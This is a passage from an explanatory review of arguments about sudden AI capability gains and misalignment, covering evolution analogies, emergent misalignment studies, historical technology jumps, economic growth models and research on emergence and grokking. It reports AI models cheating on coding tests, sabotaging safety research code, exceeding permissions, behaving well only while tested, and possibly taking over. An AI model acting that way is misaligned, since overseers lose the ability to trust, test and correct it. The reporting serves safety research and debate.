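Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces evolution with a designer. In his story, a demigod called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns during their lifetime and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa until they behave as she hoped, then leaves and returns in 2025.

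All the drives that evolution gave humans are still there, as Sotala says, but someone who knew only those drives would never have predicted many of the things people do now. People care about the position of Jupiter in the sky and the exact design of their tattoos. They take drugs to change their appetite and attention, and they satisfy their drive to explore by playing video games indoors.

In her tests, humans behaved almost as if they wanted to maximise their fitness, though none of them had heard of it. The fact that they didn't want it made little difference in that environment, but much more once people had changed their surroundings through technology. Byrnes points out that if people did want to maximise their fitness, men would offer their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors.

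The story also avoids the argument about what evolution "really" favoured. Ev might be delighted or horrified if humans replaced their DNA with some better molecule, depending on what she originally wanted. Byrnes thinks it's enough that she would be surprised, because AI developers could be surprised in the same way and might not like the result.

Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, AI developers can inspect a system's internals, supervise it as it works and stop it. One reader added that developers give AI far more detail about what people want. Language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and books of philosophy, while Ev's humans had only a few crude drives. Byrnes replied that all the experience with these models predates the change he worries about, in which AI systems begin to make discoveries and build on them without human help. He thinks testing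 before release can't give high confidence either, because a system that keeps learning will meet ideas that nobody thought to test. He considers supervision much more important, and whether it can work depends on how much of the AI's reasoning people can follow.

### Judging and producing

Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's grasp of human values should extend to situations it can't yet create.

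Millidge draws part of his evidence from how developers train language models. They often use a reward model, a program that scores the main model's answers, and train the main model to get higher scores. The reward model can be a small addition to a large network, and developers put much less effort into it than into the main model. This suggests that judging answers is easier than producing them. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do, which Millidge expects because the text that models learn from is full of people discussing their values.

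He compares this with mathematics, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 7,919 × 6,841 = 54,173,879 with one multiplication, but finding those two factors by trying primes one after another takes hundreds of divisions. Similarly, young children know when things aren't going as they want long before they can do much about it. An AI can also be cautious about values by treating any outcome it is unsure of as bad and avoiding it, which it can't do with abilities.

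The comparison with arithmetic is limited, because there is no agreed test for whether a plan to reorganise an economy is good, as there is for whether a multiplication is correct. Millidge points out that a powerful system might search for outcomes that its reward model scores too highly. A reward model that wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 will seldom be wrong about the first plan it scores, but an AI that searches through a million harmful plans for ones the model will approve can expect to find 100. Millidge also says that he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in an AI, or which values developers should choose.

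His argument is about whether an AI will understand our values. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". On this view, the main danger is that an AI could know what its supervisors want and still pursue something else. This is also why Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him.

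### When each side is right

Byrnes thinks the two sides imagine different amounts of human supervision. He says he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. Similarly, an AI that reliably cared about what people want could apply that preference to inventions far beyond human understanding. Millidge's claim seems reasonable if people check each new discovery and say what they think of it, which is roughly how people used AI when Byrnes was writing in January 2025.

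Byrnes doubts that AI systems will be held back from making and building on their own discoveries, because systems that can do this will be too useful. Researchers often hope that AI will do most of the work of aligning later AI. Byrnes expects tools that still need people to increase researchers' output by perhaps 50%. He thinks that multiplying their output by ten, or replacing them, would require the kind of autonomous system they were hoping to make safe first.

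An autonomous AI system might keep its good motives as its abilities grow. Someone who asks it to find a site for a solar-cell factory wants it to be creative about factories, but not about how to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks such a system wouldn't be safe by default, but he doesn't consider the problem hopeless. He thinks developers might shape an AI's explicit goals better than evolution shaped ours, though those goals would have to survive repeated changes in the AI's outlook with nobody to correct them. Developers could also give AI systems social and moral instincts like ours and accept whatever they come to value, much as each human generation does with its children, but they don't train AI this way by default. Overall, Byrnes leans towards pessimism.

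### Training that spreads further than intended

Researchers can't yet test an AI that has taken the sharp left turn, but they can test how far a trained disposition spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a small set of about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, up from none before the fine-tuning.

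They also ran a control in which the user asked for the insecure code for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad misbehaviour did not appear in that case, or when the models were trained on secure code. The insecure code was almost identical in the control and the original experiment, so the models seem to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as a habit of writing bad code.

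*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to a pattern of internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. Harmful training data from four unrelated fields shared this pattern. The researchers removed or added the pattern in several ways.

| Change to the model | Rate of broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data | 27.7% |
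| The same, with the pattern removed from the model's internal activity throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with the pattern removed only from the updates to the model's parameters | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, with the pattern added to the model's internal activity | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the pattern prevented the misbehaviour and adding it was enough to produce it, which is good evidence that the pattern is a cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well and led to better behaviour elsewhere.

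The size of the effect is much less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. Some of the apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but much of that cure depended on the length of the answers, and models became susceptible again once the researchers made the lengths similar.

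These experiments support Soares on one point, since training a model on one narrow task can give it a disposition that its developers never intended. But they don't show goals failing to carry over as abilities grow, because fine-tuning didn't make the models more capable. They also count somewhat against his picture of alignment as shallow, because a small amount of training produced a disposition that spread widely, and a good disposition might spread too. Rewarding a model for good behaviour only on health questions has made it less deceptive in other fields.

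### Models that learned to cheat

Anthropic studied a more natural cause of misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a program early so the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on real training tasks they knew allowed these cheats. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When it was asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

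Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted on its own. This is closer to Soares's concern than the insecure-code result is, because good behaviour failed to carry over from one kind of situation to another. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As in the experiment with the security course, the wider behaviour depended more on how the act was framed than on the act itself. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the study is better evidence that this can happen in training than of how often it does.

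Developers have since faced a related problem in a system intended for the public. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI found the problem before release, as gradual progress is supposed to allow. But we can't tell from the tests whether the model had unwanted goals or was careless about its instructions, and a more capable system might recognise such a test and behave well until it was over.

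### Whether the danger needs suddenness

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) relies on a difference between the period when AI systems are too weak to take over and the period when a system is strong enough to do so. Developers can learn from their mistakes in the first period, but a mistake in the second could be final, so the methods they worked out earlier have to succeed on the first attempt.

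Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher Will MacAskill both objected that this reasoning depends on a sudden jump. If abilities grow gradually, they argued, developers can study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and those systems can help with the research. Max Harms, who works with the authors at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument does not depend on a jump. He argued that however slowly abilities grow, some system will be the first that could take over if it tried, and nobody can safely test beforehand how it will behave when it could really succeed.

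Both sides are partly right, because how much gradual progress helps depends on whether developers can see failures. If alignment has a 10% chance of failing in each of 20 generations of AI, and developers never notice, the chance of at least one failure is 88%. If they notice and repair nine failures out of ten, the chance that at least one gets past them is 18%, even though abilities grow by the same steps in both cases. A system that hides its goals would keep the risk close to 88% even if progress were smooth, while a large jump would leave developers few chances to find and repair failures.

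Extra time helps only if people use it. Byrnes thinks the move to systems that make their own discoveries may take a couple of years, but he has the "cynical expectation" that people will waste them.

People could lose control without any dramatic failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how institutions might hand over one decision after another to AI until humans had little influence left, though they might still be alive and prosperous. By the paper's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe only if people had permanently lost any realistic way to take the decisions back. Delegation alone doesn't show that the loss is permanent, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems and the ability to replace them.

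## Jumps in the history of technology and economic growth

Human evolution is a single case, so it can't show how often sudden jumps occur. The history of technology offers many more cases, and Google DeepMind's safety plan appeals to a base rate from that history. The fullest count of these jumps is in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), led by Katja Grace and last updated substantially in 2020.

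### How AI Impacts measured a jump

Researchers at AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed suddenly. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They found usable data for 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the strength of chess programs.

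They measured each jump by how many years early it came:

jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the old record

In one example, a record of 600 units had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later somebody reached 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years. Subtracting the five years that had passed gives a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. A jump of more than 100 years counted as large. If progress stalled for a century and then caught up all at once, the formula gives zero, though people at the time would have found the change very sudden.

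The researchers decided by eye whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, and where it began. Some trends were too short or noisy to support much of a forecast, so they called a jump robust only if they judged that it clearly broke the trend. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of more than ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all the large robust jumps.

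| Event | Measure | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 350 |
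| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 130 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Gunpowder, which dates from about the year 800, is roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1942, the best conventional explosive was 1.85 times as powerful as TNT. Explosive power per unit of weight had grown 3.7-fold in 1,142 years, doubling about every 605 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT, and about 2,400 times as powerful as the same weight of the best 1942 explosive. That is a little over 11 doublings, or about 6,800 years of progress at the old rate.

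The jump disappears when the measure is energy per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that another bomb of this type cost about $335 million in 2014 prices and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about $16,800 per ton, compared with $10,500 for TNT itself. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the figure to about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, because the price of TNT excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak.

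This helps Christiano, who regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to his argument for continuity. His argument is about what people can achieve with a given amount of resources, so cost is the fairer test of it. The evidence on cost is a much weaker answer to Soares's worry about one system gaining decisive power, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city, whatever the bomb cost.

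The first transatlantic telegraph had a similar limitation. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a 1,400-word message would have taken more than nine days, about as long as a fast ship needed to carry the same message by letter.

### What the jumps had in common

Several jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily on one quality passed a threshold on another. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first aircraft was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aircraft didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners, so the crossing record jumped. The airspeed record had no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress until 1956, when it jumped by only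 19 years' worth. This is an example of a capability overhang, because aircraft already had the speed but couldn't use it to cross the Atlantic until their range improved.

The first intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any aircraft had crossed it by then. Grace notes that someone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

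Jumps were also more common in features that people valued only incidentally. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to get that range. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship was a good idea. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

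This fits DeepMind's claim that jumps are rare where many people are working hard on a technology, but it doesn't test the claim directly. Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. The Manhattan Project shows that intense effort can produce a jump when it begins suddenly. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the jump happened because people discovered nuclear weapons only after they were already worth building. Governments hadn't spent decades making slightly better ones first because they didn't know such weapons were possible.

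The rate of progress often changed sharply at a jump. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If this holds for AI, developers who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards and shouldn't assume they have time to recover from it.

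### Selection and the choice of yardstick

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in about 32% of the trends it studied, but it had looked for trends likely to contain one and describes its figures as a loose upper bound. It also followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside those periods, which would make the figure too low. *A prior for technological discontinuities* judges that 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity and guesses that a third of these would count as large and robust on closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

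Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of its trend. The ten-year threshold weakens this evidence for smooth progress, because it excludes some very large jumps in a fast-moving field. If an AI ability doubles every four months, a ten-year jump means 30 doublings at once, or about a billionfold increase. An eightfold increase overnight would be only a one-year jump, well below the threshold.

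### Hanson's growth modes

World economic output is a much broader measure than building height. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised until 2000) fitted two million years of it with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Hanson wanted to know whether economic history could justify the high American share prices of the time, which investors defended mostly with theory.

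Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives Hanson's fitted doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Growth was about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which would take growth of 11.6% a year. In Hanson's model, industry complements farming instead of replacing it, so today's economy is a mixture of the two and grows more slowly than the industrial rate. Farming replaced hunting, which made the earlier transition sharper.

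Both transitions were short compared with the doubling time of the previous growth mode. People began farming about 10,000 years ago, a span of less than 5% of one hunting-era doubling time. Industry began about 200 years ago, less than a quarter of one farming-era doubling time. An economist in either earlier era who extrapolated past growth would not have predicted the change.

Each completed growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or roughly eight doublings. If industry does the same, Hanson infers that a new, faster mode might appear within a century. A speed-up as large as the last two would reduce the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. If the transition were also as short as the last two relative to the doubling time before it, which is now about 23 years, it would take between one and five years.

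Hanson says only that the history "weakly suggests" this, and two transitions are very few to extrapolate from. They are also better precedents for a general speed-up than for Soares's scenario, since farming and industry both spread through many societies.

### Smooth curves through the same data

Other researchers see one long acceleration rather than Hanson's separate modes. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) builds on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. In a simplified version, the growth rate of output *y* is proportional to *y*^*B*. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, each doubling is faster than the last and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

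A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* put *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. With that value and growth of 3% a year today, the next three doublings of output would take about 19, 13 and 9 years, and output would become infinite in about 61 years. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach at least 30% by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*.

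Output can't become infinite, so a growth curve that reaches infinity on a finite date must eventually fail. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, and there are now a little over 8 billion people. The *Great Eastern* appeared near the end of another such curve. The ship was a 400-year jump when measured against an exponential trend, but the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola, and against that it was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but shipbuilders failed to beat the *Great Eastern* for decades.

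The choice of curve can remove a jump entirely. Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, fitted hyperbolas to world and regional output and found no take-off from stagnation to growth, even during industrialization. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which also suggests a smooth acceleration. It uses data from the economist Brad De Long, which Hanson also used to identify his three separate growth modes.

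The same data can support both pictures partly because the early figures are so poor. De Long extended his series back to a million years BC by combining standard output figures with estimates of ancient population, so the early numbers are not measurements of output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel called most premodern growth data "extremely unreliable". He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no sign that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and a one-off transition fits the data at least as well.

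Garfinkel criticizes the smooth curve, but bad early data also weaken Hanson's case for separate growth modes. Without good figures for the change from hunting to farming, Hanson has only one well-documented transition, which isn't enough to establish a sequence. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through separate modes. A smooth acceleration would give years of warning in growth figures, while a new mode could begin in a part of the economy too small to affect them.

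### From a base rate to general intelligence

Even with perfect data, the estimated chance of a jump in AI would depend on whether past jumps are counted per year or per record. AI Impacts found that an average trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps per year, and that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. Suppose developers set 50 records on some measure of general ability over the next 20 years. The yearly rate implies about a 2% chance of at least one large robust jump, while the rate per record implies about 51%. Both figures come from the same 38 trends, and both are probably too high because of how the researchers chose the trends.

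It is also unclear which trends general intelligence resembles. If it improves through many separate advances, the closest match may be the capacity of communication cables, which grew very smoothly. If Soares is right that one simple core underlies it, nuclear weapons may be a closer match. AI Impacts attributes their jump less to the chain reaction than to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which no count of other inventions could have revealed. AI Impacts' earlier page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* called the default chance of a jump "quite low" and the arguments that AGI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". After the larger count in 2020, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

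The individual cases may be more useful to forecasters than the frequency of jumps, because some jumps came with more warning than others. Rocket speeds rose for years before a missile could cross an ocean. Nuclear explosives had no such trend to watch, and scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

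## Experiments on sudden learning in neural networks

AI researchers can produce sudden gains in neural networks under controlled conditions, whereas historians can't rerun events like the invention of nuclear weapons. Researchers can train the same network hundreds of times, save copies of it as it learns, and look inside those copies. They can then check whether there were any warning signs before a gain.

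A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Developers average the loss over many tokens, and this average falls along a smooth curve as they increase a model's size, data and computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

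A big improvement in a single skill can barely change a model's average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model suddenly learns to add, so the probability it gives to those digits rises from 10% to almost 100%. Its loss on those digits falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023. If the model learns thousands of small skills suddenly but at different times, its average loss still appears to fall smoothly.

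### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of skills that seemed to appear suddenly. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example was arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers.

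Experts sometimes drew the wrong conclusion when a model failed at one size. Given a single example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without a major change of design.

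Some techniques for using models were emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning didn't help until models reached around 100 billion parameters, and one method of training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A developer who tried these techniques on a small model would have rejected both.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use the word "emergence" for several claims, including that a skill improves sharply with scale and that a model has a skill nobody specifically trained. Soares's scenario depends on the second claim, but the experiments below mostly concern the first.

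### Marking the same answers two ways

The best-known challenge to these results concerns how researchers score the answers. For example, two models try to add 4,812 and 7,365, which make 12,177. One answers 12,167 and the other answers 98,304. If only exact answers count, both models score zero, even though the first got four of the five digits right and the second got none.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that marking of this kind creates most of the jumps. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, following the power law (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *α* is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*). The chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is about *p*^*L*, the same formula as for the hundred-step job, while the average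 number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*).

The table applies both formulas to five-digit answers from hypothetical models, treating each digit as a token. The smallest model has a loss of 2 per digit, and each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss to a third of its previous value.

| Parameters | One digit right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
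| 1 billion | 51% | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| 10 billion | 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 100 billion | 93% | 69% | 0.4 |
| 1 trillion | 98% | 88% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong digits falls by over 40% before the share of fully correct answers reaches 4%. Exact marking hides this early progress, so the two smallest models seem unable to do the sums and the third seems to improve suddenly. Small tests exaggerate the jump further. The smallest model would get only about one sum in 22,000 right, so it would score zero on an ordinary test.

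Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. The jumps also disappeared under exact marking when the researchers used many more problems, which showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

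Wei and colleagues had already warned that giving credit only for exact answers could disguise steady improvement, and they found that loss was improving on six emergent tasks while the scores were still flat. But they also pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and that they couldn't predict from the improving loss when the scores would rise.

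Shah and colleagues raise the more practical objection that researchers may find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump. Its smoothness would then be partly a product of hindsight. People often need the whole answer to be right anyway, and some tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass every test, have no obvious graded score.

Before the jump in arithmetic, models were already getting fewer digits wrong and occasionally gave a correct answer in a very large test. But a developer could have used these early signs only by deciding in advance to test arithmetic.

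### Jumps that survived graded scoring

Some jumps remained even when researchers used graded scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their training loss instead of their size, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test. Performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. The threshold was the same when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the correct choice, or its Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. Loss is fairly predictable, so a developer who knew the threshold could forecast when a model would reach it, but finding the threshold requires a model that has already passed it.

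Chance affects a network's abilities more than can be seen from a single curve of performance against size. Developers set a network's initial parameters at random, using a number called a seed, and usually train only one large model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds. They taught the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong.

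As the networks got bigger, the share that learned the skill rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A laboratory that trained hundreds of networks at each size would see the success rate rise steadily, but one that trained a single network at each size would see only passes and failures, probably with a jump from one to the other.

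This partly supports both sides of the dispute. An individual network either learns the skill or doesn't, so the jump isn't just a product of how the test is scored. But the size at which one network jumps isn't a fixed threshold. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size, three layers or two attention heads per layer, below which practically no network succeeded, but most networks needed to be much larger. For safety testing, this means that a dangerous skill missing from one model could be present in another of the same size. A developer can't afford to train a hundred copies of its largest model to find out how likely that is.

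They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. For each mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, they retrained 80 copies of the model, each with part of it randomly reset. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, they all scored roughly at chance or better.

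Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on MMLU largely to models learning the multiple-choice format. If so, this is a small capability overhang, because the lack of one trivial skill was holding down scores in dozens of subjects. It also shows how easily a rise in test scores can be mistaken for new knowledge of law, history and mathematics.

### Grokking

Comparing finished models of different sizes reveals little about how a skill develops. To see that, researchers follow a single network through its training.

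In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case of delayed learning. They used arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They trained a small network on half of the division problems for a clock with 97 numbers and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, it answered nearly all the training problems correctly. It showed very little sign of solving the others until step 100,000, and became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this late change from memorising to generalising "grokking".

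The improvement looks sudden partly because the chart marks training steps in powers of ten. It could have lasted several hundred thousand steps and still taken up little space on that axis. The long delay depends on having few training problems. With more of them, performance on the two halves improved more or less together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network was doing during the delay. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums in addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and then examined the trained network. It had learned to turn each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers became a rotation around a circle. For each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, the network in effect calculated cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. It did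 this at five frequencies *w*, and the resulting waves reinforced one another at the right answer.

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could test how well earlier saved copies of the network performed using only those frequencies, or without them. Training had three phases, measured in epochs, or complete passes through the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | On unseen sums |
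|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | It stores the training answers | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method develops | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Sudden improvement |

The new method developed gradually for about 8,000 epochs before the visible jump. The jump came late because the memorised answers interfered until weight decay removed them. Weight decay is a steady pressure towards smaller parameters during training. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) connects this result with Schaeffer's because in both cases a finer measure shows progress that the usual score misses. Unlike Schaeffer's measure, which uses only the model's answers, Nanda's requires a detailed understanding of the model's internals.

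The measure based on the five frequencies has limited use as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues found those frequencies by studying a network that had already learned to add. They say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. The sum of the squared parameters also fell before the jump, and calculating it required no knowledge of the skill. An observer could have used it to see that something was changing, but not what the network was about to learn.

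### The circuits behind in-context learning

Language models go through a similar transition. In-context learning is the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, which lets a user teach a model a new task with a few examples in a prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how this ability develops in 34 models.

They traced much of it to a circuit made of attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. One head marks each token with the token before it. A second, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the model will predict "Dursley" the next time it reaches "Mrs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

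Induction heads formed abruptly, when the models had trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, only 1–2% of the way through training for large models. In the same period, the advantage a model gained from a longer text rose from less than 0.15 units of loss to about 0.4 and stayed there. The change was large enough to make a bump in the overall loss curve. It also made some predictions worse. When the opening of *Harry Potter* first mentions "Mrs Potter", a model with induction heads gives "Potter" a lower probability than it did before they formed, because it predicts "Dursley".

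The researchers also tested whether the circuit caused the improvement. Ordinary one-layer networks can't form induction heads, and they never gained much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer could form the heads, one-layer networks gained the ability too, and larger models gained it earlier than before. Removing the heads from small models took away most of the ability. For large models, the evidence is only that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, and the researchers sometimes had as few as 15 saved copies of a model to establish that timing.

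Researchers could detect the bump in the loss without knowing about the skill, but the bump appeared only when the transition happened. Part of the circuit forms earlier. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tracked the head that marks each token with the one before it, in 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. The order in which the models formed this head predicted almost exactly the order in which they gained the full skill (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head typically formed 975 steps, or about 15% of training, before the full skill.

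Howe then designed a case to make the method fail. It used an artificial language where the first head was useful for another reason, so the head formed in all ten models that could not acquire the full skill and gave a false alarm each time. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Even so, the method works only for skills that researchers have already identified and broken down into parts, and Howe tested it only on small models.

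### Supplying the missing pattern

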